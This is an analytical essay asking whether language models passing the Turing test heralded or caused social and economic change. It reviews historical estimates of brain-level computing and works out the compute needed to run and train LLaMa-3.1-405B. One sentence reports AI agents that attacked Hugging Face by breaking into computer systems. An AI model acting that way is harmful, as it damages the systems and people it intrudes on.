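Much of what has happened began before GPT-4.5 passed the short Turing test in March 2025, so the pass could not have been an early sign of it. OpenAI already had billions of dollars in revenue by then. The first "Canaries" study traced the fall in young people's employment back to late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI was also already selling o1, one of the reasoning models whose methods led to today's programming agents.

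The date of the pass is also partly an accident. Meta released LLaMa-3.1-405B in July 2024, and Jones and Bergen later showed that it could pass with a suitable persona prompt. If someone had run the trial with that prompt in the summer of 2024, the milestone would have come at least half a year earlier with the same technology.

A good early sign of transformation should also give us information that we couldn't get more easily in other ways. In March 2025, anyone who wanted to know whether AI would soon write most of a company's code could have learned more from programming tests than from five-minute chats. The models' later history supports this point. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, the best at passing for human, within about a year, while continuing to develop the reasoning models.

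The herald claim looks better over a longer period. Suppose someone in 1990 had predicted that once machines could pass for people in conversation, they would be within a few years of doing serious research and engineering. Many experts would have laughed, but the prediction now seems roughly right. The two abilities are connected because the same basic method, training a very large network on human writing, gave models both their conversational ability and the foundation of their programming skill. Passing the test was therefore a fair but imprecise sign that the method worked. Whether the predicted change in society will follow is still an open question.

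The claim that passing the Turing test heralds social and economic transformation would gain support if the share of AI-using firms reporting a change in staff numbers rose well above 4%, if productivity grew for several years at rates with no recent precedent, or if outside researchers confirmed that AI was doing good research without much help. It would lose support if AI's share of research stopped growing while people still had to do the difficult part, or if the 1.4% gain that executives predict proved correct and the following years brought no more than that. A slump in AI investment would be harder to interpret, because it might show only that investors had expected too much too soon.

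### Whether passing caused them

We can test the causal claim by supposing that every model had always said it was a machine. OpenAI and Anthropic would have lost few of their customers, who know they are paying for software. Engineers don't need to think a colleague wrote the code in order to use it, and employers who hire fewer graduates because of AI know that it isn't a person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were breaking into computer systems. Hackers sometimes impersonate people to obtain a password, but they don't need to do this to exploit a software flaw.

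GPT-4o is the clearest example of a system that failed the Turing test badly and was still a great commercial success. It won only 21% of its games, slightly fewer than ELIZA, but for more than a year it was the standard model in ChatGPT, one of the most popular products in the world.

Fraud and secret persuasion are exceptions, since they often depend on people not knowing who is writing to them. Some ordinary business uses may also be exceptions. Garcia Luna reports that about 15% of American firms used AI for sales and marketing, and nearly 10% for public relations and communications. A personal sales letter would probably be less appealing if it were labeled as written by a program. But people already know that advertisements aren't personal messages, so much of this work would continue even if it were labeled.

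The ability to converse still matters. Someone who can't program can now describe a spreadsheet in ordinary English and get one, and AI would probably not have spread so fast if users had to learn a special language first. Much of what a machine needs to pass the test is the ability to understand what people write and answer sensibly, which is useful in itself. The machine must also hide that it is a machine, but that has contributed little to the changes so far.

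Researchers could check this using the disclosure laws that took effect in 2026, by comparing how much people use, trust and buy from the same services before and after the label appears, or in places with and without the law. A sharp fall would show that much of this use, trust and spending had depended on concealment. If people carry on as before, the causal claim could hold only for services that break the law, and researchers will have to look for effects in fraud losses and in how readily strangers trust one another online.

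## Claims that existing supercomputers were already enough

Long before a machine passed the Turing test, some writers argued that computers already had enough power to do it, or soon would. Turing thought in 1950 that the machines of his day were fast enough and needed only more storage. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the human brain's computing power, and by 2005 a supercomputer had exceeded his estimate for the brain. Yet no machine passed a controlled three-party test until 2025. Most of these writers knew that hardware alone would not be enough, but they disagreed about whether the main thing missing was a program, time for the machine to learn, or funding.

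### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing started from estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, or bits. He preferred the lower estimates, and he thought that people use only a small part of this storage for higher kinds of thinking and most of it for visual memories. So he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man. That is 125 megabytes, about half of what he calculated for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It is also nearly 6,000 times the capacity of the computer at Manchester, where he worked, which stored 174,380 bits.

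Turing did not ask for faster computers, because the parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He thought this margin would cover any inefficiency.

The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. Working every day at his rate, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits, so he was imagining that they would fill the whole store by hand. He remarked that a quicker method seemed desirable, and proposed writing a much simpler program that imitated a child's mind and then teaching it. As a first approximation, he expected the teaching to take about as much work as educating a human child.

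By 1985 the Cray-2 supercomputer had more than ten times the memory Turing thought necessary, but nobody had a program that could pass the test. This fits his view that programming was the main difficulty, and he was also right that the program would have to learn most of what it knew. But he measured the work of learning by the teachers' effort and did not estimate how much computing it would take. He may also have underestimated the storage needed. The language models that have passed store far more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits, although a smaller program might be possible.

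### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Turing had compared computers with nerve cells only loosely. Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wanted to measure brains and computers on the same scale, so he looked for a part of the nervous system whose work engineers had already reproduced. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. His unit was MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

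1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina does this for about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

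The last step in Moravec's estimate is the weakest, because it scales from the retina to the brain by volume. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only a thousand times as many. Scaling by neuron count would give one million MIPS, and he says the most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million, so by that measure they were already fast enough. Volume may be the better guide, since a typical neuron in the cortex has thousands of connections and the wiring takes up space, but the choice changes the answer by a factor of a hundred.

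Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but nobody had measured that efficiency. If it were one in three thousand, the same calculation would give the brain 9 billion MIPS, so the check shows only that the estimate is not absurd. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had put a humanlike computer at 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the later estimate.

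### Why nobody would lend the machine

On the 1998 figures, the biggest supercomputers were "within a factor of a hundred" of a human mind, and Moravec expected their successors ten years later to be more than powerful enough. He did not expect anyone to use them to imitate a human. A supercomputer cost about $20 million and could do physical simulations that nothing cheaper could do, so he saw no sense in using one to replicate a single person when millions of real people were available. He thought humanlike machines would become worthwhile only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

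A $20 million machine that lasts five years costs $4 million a year, not counting electricity. That would pay a hundred people $40,000 a year each, while the 1998 machine would have thought at perhaps a thirtieth of the speed of one person.

This is a good reason not to employ such a machine, but a weaker reason not to build one as a demonstration. IBM had just spent years on a computer that did something a human could already do, and got a great deal of publicity for it. Moravec also pointed out that a big computer could do the learning once, at the factory, and the makers could then copy the result into any number of cheaper machines. If so, the supercomputer would produce the design for a million artificial people, and comparing its cost with one person's wages would no longer make sense. But he imagined that the factory machine might need to be a thousand times as powerful as those running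 the copies, and no supercomputer of 1998 or 2008 came near that.

Moravec thought lack of money also explained why AI had made so little progress. In a passage quoted in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he wrote that AI researchers had been stuck for several decades at about 1 MIPS, the power of an insect's brain, because their budgets shrank as quickly as computing became cheaper. They used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $100,000 machines by the early 1980s, and many worked on personal computers in the 1990s. A researcher in 1990 might therefore have had no more computing power than her teachers, even though far more powerful supercomputers existed.

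### Bostrom's range and his postscripts

Bostrom used Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second as a lower estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI and calculated an upper estimate by counting signals in the brain. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with about 5,000 connections (synapses) each. He assumed each synapse carries 100 signals a second, each containing 5 bits. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he rounded to 10<sup>17</sup>. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher, and that it might be much lower because many neurons fire together and repeat the same message.

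When he wrote in December 1997, the fastest computer did 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. Based on how fast computers were improving, he expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for equally powerful machines.

Bostrom then updated the paper four times. In 1998 he noted an order for a machine that would do 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second for $85 million. In 2000 he thought progress was ahead of schedule, because IBM's planned Blue Gene computer would exceed 10<sup>15</sup> by about 2005. His October 2005 postscript reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup>, which was short of the plan but more than twice Moravec's estimate. He added that an estimate based on the early stages of hearing had also come out at about 10<sup>14</sup>,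 and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

This would not have surprised him, because he had always treated software as a separate problem. He hoped researchers would copy the brain's basic principles, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would understand them well enough to make this possible by 2012. In the last postscript, dated 12 March 2008, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

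### The Rensselaer plan

That same week, a group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State was in the news for planning to pass a version of the Turing test with a supercomputer. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher who headed the institute's cognitive science department, led the group. The institute's announcement of 10 March 2008, *Bringing Second Life To Life*, described something more modest, a simulated four-year-old called Eddie who lived in the online world Second Life.

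Eddie took a test that psychologists give to children. Someone puts a teddy bear in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. Young children tend to name the new place, because they don't yet realise that the first person has a false belief. The Rensselaer software translated the English conversation into formal logic, and a theorem prover (a program that deduces conclusions from stated facts and rules) worked out Eddie's answer. Eddie got it wrong, as a four-year-old would. After the researchers improved his reasoning, he got it right.

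The Turing test came up four days later, in press reports about Rascals, the group's software for building such characters. According to The Kurzweil Library's *AI researchers think ‘Rascals’ can pass Turing test* (2008), which summarises an article in *EE Times*, the researchers thought passing might now be possible "in a limited way" with a Blue Gene. The machine would control a character in a virtual world, and human players would try to tell whether a person was controlling it. Bringsjord's group was recording the character's whole background, including his schooling and family. The technology site Engadget, as reposted in CR4's *Rascals" AI could pass Turing test* (2008), reported that the character was modelled on a graduate student and that the test would take place in October 2008.

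*Engineering Zombies (Part 1)* (Melito, 2008), an interview with Bringsjord, describes a $100 million partnership between the institute, IBM and New York State, with Blue Gene machines containing 32,768 processors. The whole centre provided more than 100 teraflops, or 10<sup>14</sup> arithmetic operations a second, which is Moravec's figure for the human brain. However, the partners had set up the centre for nanotechnology, so Bringsjord's group would have had to share it with the kind of scientific work that Moravec expected to take priority.

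Bringsjord wanted the computing power because his method was slow. He told iTnews (*Child-like intelligence created in Second Life*) that reasoning by formal logic and theorems is not automatically fast, and his team was already struggling to sort the growing amount of knowledge a character acquires. Eddie was a four-year-old with few beliefs, but according to Engadget's *AI hits Second Life* (2008), Bringsjord thought fully imitating an adult would take a supercomputer.

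A faster computer is of limited help with this kind of problem. Suppose a program has to check every pair of facts to see whether anything follows from them. A thousand facts make about 500,000 pairs, and a million facts make about 500 billion. A computer a thousand times as fast can therefore handle only about 32 times as many facts in the same time. The gain is smaller still when an argument combines more than two facts, as real arguments often do. Programmers can avoid many of these checks, but they need a method for working out which facts matter to a question.

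No result of the October test seems to have been published, and the test may never have taken place. In April, *Researchers create child AI simulation* (2008), an article in the student newspaper The Polytechnic, described the project as having reached a proof of concept. In June 2011 a reader of CR4 asked what had happened, having found almost no news from after the spring of 2008, but nobody answered. Bringsjord said in the Mind Matters News podcast *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022) that a machine that could pass was "nowhere to be found", unless the testers cheated by making the conditions easy enough.

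One well-equipped group with a particular method didn't succeed, or at least never reported success, which isn't enough to show that a Blue Gene was too weak to pass the Turing test. The group had also promised less than the headlines suggested, because a character who talks mainly about his own life and beliefs faces a much narrower test than Turing's.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to settle the hardware question. It compares several ways of estimating the answer in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a computer does in a second. These operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

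One of Carlsmith's methods resembles Bostrom's. He assumes that the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The main difference is the firing rate. With one signal a second instead of a hundred, Bostrom's formula would have given 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

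Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed. The table shows when the world's fastest supercomputer reached the main estimates. Data for 2005 come from Bostrom's postscript, and data for later years come from the TOP500 list, the usual ranking of supercomputers.

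| Estimate | Operations per second | Fastest supercomputer reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, and Bostrom's lower figure | 10<sup>14</sup> | By 2005 |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008 |
| Bostrom's upper figure, and the top of Carlsmith's range | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2018 |

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a computer that could match a brain existed seventeen years before GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. Carlsmith also notes that a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could do up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so Moravec's forecast of $1,000 in the 2020s was close. But Carlsmith warns that creating or training the software is a substantial further challenge.

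### From a brain to a conversation

All of these later estimates are for a whole brain, but a witness in a Turing test only has to converse, not see, walk or control a heartbeat. This suggests that a whole-brain estimate may be far too high for the test. Turing allowed for this difference when he left out the storage used for visual memories.

The estimate could also be too low, because the computing power needed to match a given amount of brain tissue depends on the task. The retina does work that would take a computer 1,000 MIPS, but Moravec points out that a person doing general calculation manages less than a millionth of one MIPS. Nobody had worked out the equivalent figure for conversation. Bostrom argued that extrapolating from the retina should, if anything, exaggerate the requirement, since evolution has probably made a simple process like finding edges more efficient than abstract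 thought. His argument is plausible, but it assumes that programmers could find an efficient way to do the brain's other work, as they had for finding edges.

The low estimates rely heavily on the assumption that programs can be very efficient. Moravec's figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he admits is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed that programs could instead reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without modelling each one. Bostrom pointed out that if researchers can learn to write such programs only by building a whole artificial brain and then simplifying it, the first one will still need the larger computer.

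Simulating neurons in detail takes much more computing power. The Blue Brain project, which IBM and a Swiss institute began in 2005, set out to model 10,000 neurons in real time on a computer doing 2.28 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. Bostrom calculated that a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. Scaling up to the 10<sup>11</sup> neurons in his paper would give ten times as much, though his figure is about right for the cortex alone. No computer on the TOP500 list had reached even the lower figure by 2025.

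People who think a machine must copy the brain closely can therefore argue that existing supercomputers were never enough. But Bostrom treated the computing needed for such a copy as an upper limit. A detailed simulation that worked would prove that this much computing was sufficient, but a program that left out most of the brain's chemistry might do just as well. The case for copying the brain is even weaker for the Turing test, because the interrogator sees only text.

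A more serious omission is learning time. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person and had Moravec's full 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would need twenty years to learn what a twenty-year-old has learned. A supercomputer of 1998, at a thirtieth of that speed, would need six hundred years. Being "within a factor of a hundred" of the required speed is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, because the shortfall can add centuries of learning. Many computers working together could shorten this, and a machine that only had to converse might have less to learn.

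### Whether faster computers lead to better programs

Bringsjord told Mind Matters News that predictions based on computing speed reflect a "hardware fetish". He said the hard part is to discover the process that the hardware should carry out and describe it precisely enough to program. He had said much the same in 2008, in another part of the interview, *Dumb Humans and Ruthless Machines (Part 3)*, where he held that fast calculation "is not at the heart of human intelligence" (Melito, 2008). His request for a Blue Gene was consistent with this view, because he wanted the supercomputer to run a process that he believed he had partly worked out.

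A reader commenting on Slashdot's *AI Researchers Say 'Rascals' Might Pass Turing Test* argued that if processing speed were the only obstacle, a slow computer could still give a humanlike answer after a month. A computer about 2.5 million times as fast would give the same answer in a second. Nobody could produce such an answer in 2008, even slowly, so something other than speed must have been missing.

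The argument is sound as long as the slow computer has enough memory, but it leaves out how people find programs. They usually try something, look at the result and change it. A researcher who can try 500 things in a morning when each takes a second to run would need about forty years, a whole working life, if each took a month. So slow computers can be the reason nobody has found the right program.

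Moravec gives the example of software that reads printed text. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, such programs relied on descriptions of letter shapes written by people. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. Faster computers had made a new method practical, as well as speeding up the old one. Language models also learn from examples.

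Even so, someone with a free supercomputer in 2005 would probably not have used it to train a language model. Bostrom, who favoured machines that learn, wrote that backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Engineers have since used it to train much larger ones, including the models in the recent trials. Bringsjord preferred explicit logic and in 2022 still dismissed most machine learning as "shallow AI". He also said that no machine could turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story without plagiarism, at about the time people began routinely using ChatGPT to do this.

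If the experts were this wrong about which method would work, one big computer was a poor way to find the right one, because a Blue Gene on loan would have gone to a single group to pursue its favourite idea, as it did at Rensselaer. Cheap computers let thousands of people try ideas that their colleagues thought hopeless. This may be a better reason for Moravec's emphasis on price than the one he gave, which was that people cost less than supercomputers.

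## The computing needed to run and to create a program that passes

In 2008 Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had a Blue Gene supercomputer that could have run Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, a program that passes a five-minute Turing test. With a persona prompt, LLaMa won 56% of its games. Creating it on the same machine with Meta's training method would have taken about 16,500 years. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.5, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives LLaMa's size and describes its training, so we can calculate the computing LLaMa needs without first estimating the power of the brain.

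### What a reply takes

LLaMa has 405 billion parameters, which fill about 810 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors (GPUs) has only 640 GB of fast memory, so Meta ran the 16-bit version on two servers. It also made a smaller version that stores most of the parameters in 8 bits each but keeps some layers at 16 bits. By the dimensions Meta gives, this version fills about 490 GB. According to vLLM (2024), an open-source project for running language models, the smaller version works on a single eight-GPU server. Meta compared scores for 100,000 responses from the two versions and found very little difference.

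The copy that passed was probably of the smaller kind. *Large language models pass the Turing test*, the 2025 preprint of the American trials, reports that Jones and Bergen used the "Turbo" version of LLaMa. According to *Llama 3.1* (2024), a post by the hosting company Together AI, Turbo versions stored parameters in 8 bits at the time, though it warned that this might change. NVIDIA has fitted the model onto two GPUs by using 4 bits per parameter, or about 200 GB, but the trials don't show whether that version would pass.

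For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can generate text, counts this as two operations per parameter, so LLaMa needs about 8.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. Comparing each token with the earlier ones adds only about 2% in a conversation of 2,000 tokens, by the same study's formulas.

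An English token averages about four characters, so a 40-character question and an 80-character answer total about 30 tokens. Reading a token takes as much arithmetic as writing one, so the whole exchange needs about 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP.

### Which computers could have run it

The table compares this requirement with the speeds of four machines. ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, was the fastest supercomputer of 1997, and Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, was the first to exceed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The supercomputers' speeds are TOP500 benchmark results, and the modern server's is its nominal speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The last column allows for programs that achieve only a tenth of these speeds, because thousands of processors would have to exchange results in each of LLaMa's 126 layers before starting the next.

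| Machine | Memory | FLOP/s | 30 tokens at full speed | 30 tokens at one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 594 GB | 1.34 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 18 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Rensselaer's Blue Gene, 2008 | At least 8,000 GB | 7.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | About 100,000 GB | 1.03 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.02 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Server with eight H100 GPUs | 640 GB | 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

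Both 2008 machines could clearly have run LLaMa in a conversation. Each had enough memory for the 16-bit version, and the Blue Gene would have answered faster than a person can type even at a tenth of its speed. Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer therefore had a big enough computer for the short test but no program that could pass it.

ASCI Red is a borderline case. Its memory could hold the 8-bit version but not the 16-bit one. Its speed might just have been enough, because the trials' software delayed the machine's replies by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing. With that delay, an 80-character answer would take 24 seconds to appear, and ASCI Red at full speed could have generated it in 18. At a tenth of that speed, it would have managed only one or two answers in a five-minute game, which would have made the interrogator suspicious.

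A slow computer would have been better suited to the format of the Finnish trial in *Cultural Competence in Context*, which had no time limit and showed judges both answers at once. A witness that took three minutes over each short reply might not have stood out. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the model used in that trial, ChatGPT 5.2, so the trial doesn't show whether a slow computer could have run it.

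The model also has to process its persona prompt. If the prompt and the rules come to 1,500 tokens, this takes 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, or about 17 seconds on the Blue Gene and 15 minutes on ASCI Red at full speed. At a tenth of full speed, those times become about 3 minutes and 2.5 hours. But because the prompt is the same in every game, the computer can process it beforehand, store the intermediate results in less than 1 GB, and process only the new messages during the game.

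The computer must also fetch the parameters from memory for every token it writes, which can take longer than the arithmetic. The eight H100s can together fetch about 27,000 GB a second, so they need about 18 milliseconds per token to fetch the 490 GB. Thirty tokens then take about half a second, rather than the 3 milliseconds needed for the arithmetic alone, but a user would hardly notice the difference.

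The old supercomputers were better balanced in this respect. ASCI Red had about 4,500 nodes (small computers working together), each with its own memory, so each would have had to fetch only about 0.1 GB of parameters per token. At roughly 0.5 GB a second, this would have taken 0.2 seconds, or 6 seconds for 30 tokens. The arithmetic would have taken three times as long, so memory speed would not have been ASCI Red's main problem.

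The 8-bit version of LLaMa takes up nearly 4,000 times the 10<sup>9</sup> bits that Turing thought might be enough. A smaller program might also pass, so his figure could still turn out to be right. Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for a human brain is about a hundred times the rate LLaMa needs to finish the short exchange within the 24-second typing delay.

### What it took to create the program

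To train LLaMa, Meta had it predict the next token throughout a collection of 15.6 trillion tokens. For each token, the computer first calculates the prediction, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on choosing training text, uses the resulting rule to estimate the cost of many models:

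training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For LLaMa this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which matches the figure Meta reports. That is as much computing as 1.6 trillion of the short exchanges described above, or about 200 for every person alive.

| Machine | Training at full speed | Training at one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 900,000 years | 9 million years |
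| Rensselaer's Blue Gene, 2008 | 16,500 years | 165,000 years |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 1,200 years | 12,000 years |
| Server with eight H100 GPUs | 150 years | 1,500 years |
| Frontier, 2022 | 400 days | 11 years |

In June 2008, the 500 computers on the TOP500 list together performed about 1.17 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Even if all of them had worked only on training LLaMa, with no time lost in communication, they would have needed about a century.

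Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first computer on the list to exceed 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. At its benchmark speed of 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, training would have taken about 400 days. That benchmark uses 64-bit arithmetic, but language models can use less precise numbers, and Frontier was about six times as fast with these. Training could therefore take two or three months if the program runs efficiently.

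Meta trained the model in about that time with up to 16,384 H100s. Each one averaged roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, about 40% of its nominal speed, and at that rate the whole calculation takes 67 days. Even a company with Meta's experience had trouble keeping so many processors working together. In one 54-day period, the training stopped 466 times. Faulty hardware caused most of the 419 unplanned stoppages.

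A computer that could comfortably run LLaMa therefore existed by 2008, but one that could have trained it within a year came about twelve years later. In November 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 2.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on HPL-AI, a benchmark that allows less precise arithmetic. At that speed, training LLaMa would take about 220 days.

### The text that older machines lacked

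In 1997, even someone with a fast enough computer would have had too little digital text to train a model like LLaMa. LLaMa's training text comes to about 60 trillion characters, or 60 terabytes. In 1999 the computer scientists Steve Lawrence and C. Lee Giles estimated that the whole public web contained about 6 terabytes of text. Libraries held a great deal more, but mostly on paper. A quarter of LLaMa's training text was about mathematics and reasoning and another 17% was computer code, so a model that only had to pass the test might need much less text, though nobody knows how much less.

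By 2008 the web was much larger, but text collected from it still has to be filtered. Meta removed duplicates, boilerplate and low-quality pages, partly with filters trained on labels generated by Llama 2, its previous language model. Someone starting in 2008 would have had no such model to use.

Training on web text also doesn't produce a model that follows instructions. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a persona prompt by adding more advice about slang instead of adopting the persona. Meta therefore trained LLaMa further in six rounds, using example conversations and people's judgements about which of two answers was better. Earlier versions of the model wrote many of the examples, so Meta didn't have to hire people to write them all. The 2008 team would have had to start with examples written by people.

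### Running a program and finding one

Rensselaer could have run LLaMa in 2008 if the model's parameters had been available. They would have fitted on a few ordinary hard disks. But nobody at the time could have worked out their values, and a larger computer alone would not have made that possible.

Aaronson revised his essay on computational complexity in August 2011 to include the mathematician Gil Kalai's point that an efficient program that passes the Turing test might exist but be computationally intractable to find. Similarly, anyone who has the combination to a lock can open it in seconds, but someone without it may have to try millions of combinations. In the worst case Kalai imagined, the work of finding the program would grow exponentially, as the size of the lookup table does, and people might never be able to write it.

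Trying programs at random would be hopeless, because the 8-bit version of LLaMa is a string of about four trillion bits and each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings. Training instead changes all the parameters slightly after each batch of text, in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions, so it can make progress without trying most of the possible strings.

LLaMa shows that Kalai's worst case doesn't hold for a five-minute test. Finding a program that passes took far more computing than running it, but people did find one. The worst case may still hold for harder tests, because a method that finds a program that converses well for five minutes may not find one that can withstand days of expert questioning.

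The 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP also leaves out much of the search, because it covers only the final training of a model whose design Meta had already chosen. To choose the size, Meta first trained many small models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters. It extrapolated from the results to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what it used. Each experiment took between 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The one that needed the least computing would have occupied ASCI Red for 52 days, or Rensselaer's Blue Gene for nearly a day. The one that needed the most would have taken the Blue Gene more than four years.

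A researcher in 1997 who suspected that large networks trained on text were the answer would have found this very hard to show. With sole use of the world's fastest computer, she could have run about seven of Meta's least compute-intensive experiments a year. Meta also started with a network design and training methods that other researchers had spent decades developing, with many failures that aren't included in any FLOP count.

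### How better algorithms lower the cost

Better methods would reduce the computing needed to train a model as good as LLaMa below what one company used in 2024. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If this trend continued after LLaMa, training an equally good model two years later would take about an eighth as much computing.

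The old machines would need much larger reductions in computation. For Roadrunner to train such a model in a year, the computation required would have to fall by a factor of 1,200, or about ten halvings. At eight months per halving, that would take nearly seven years from 2024. Rensselaer's Blue Gene would need fourteen halvings, or more than nine years. If the trend lasted that long, people in the 2030s might know how to train a passing model in a year on a computer from 2008. That computer would have been powerful enough all along, but the necessary methods would have taken another quarter of a century to discover.

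This extrapolation probably overstates what small computers could have done. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested several of the improvements behind the trend at small scale and found that they explained only a small part of it. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing used, above all the transformer, the type of network that LLaMa uses. If they are right, much of the measured progress helps companies with huge computers more than it would have helped someone with a single Blue Gene.

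Better training text can also reduce the computing needed to create a model. *UberWeb* lists an 8-billion-parameter model that the company DatologyAI trained on one trillion tokens with 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Meta trained a model of the same size on fifteen trillion tokens, which took fifteen times as much computing. DatologyAI also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which Roadrunner could have done in about seven months at full speed. There is no evidence that either DatologyAI model could pass a Turing test, though, so creating a program that passes may take more computing than these models did.

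### The smallest model known to pass

LLaMa-3.1-405B is the only model with a published size known to have passed a controlled three-party test. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or ChatGPT 5.2, which also passed, so one of them could have fewer parameters. ELIZA is far smaller than any of these models, but it won only about a fifth of its games.

The evidence about smaller models is limited. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes an online trial in which 17 people talked with one another and with several AI models, including a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. The participants told people from machines with 72% accuracy, so the models didn't pass as a group. But participants were most accurate against the largest model, and a model's size had no clear relation to how easily they detected it. All the models wrote much longer messages than people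 did, and the 8-billion-parameter model's messages were about twice as long as the other models'. A prompt asking for short messages might have removed this clue, as a similar instruction did in Finland.

In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read discussions like those on social media, some written by people and some generated by a model, and had to identify the human ones. They were right 61% of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was harder to detect than GPT-4o. This wasn't a Turing test, because participants couldn't ask questions, but it suggests that a medium-sized model can copy the way people write in groups.

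Benchmark results also make it plausible that a smaller model could pass. To play a persona, a model mainly has to follow detailed instructions while it chats. On a standard test of following instructions, Meta reports scores of 88.6% for its 405-billion-parameter model, 87.5% for the 70-billion one and 80.4% for the 8-billion one. The two larger models score so closely that the 70-billion-parameter model might well pass with a good prompt. A trial could settle this cheaply, since the model is free to download and the test needs only a few hundred short games.

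If the 8-billion-parameter model could pass, that would change the estimate of the computing needed to run a passing program more than the estimate for creating one. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 16 GB, and ASCI Red could have handled a 30-token exchange in under four seconds even at a tenth of its speed. A 1997 computer would then clearly have been enough to run a passing program. But training the model took about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which would have taken Roadrunner 22 years and Rensselaer's Blue Gene about 310.

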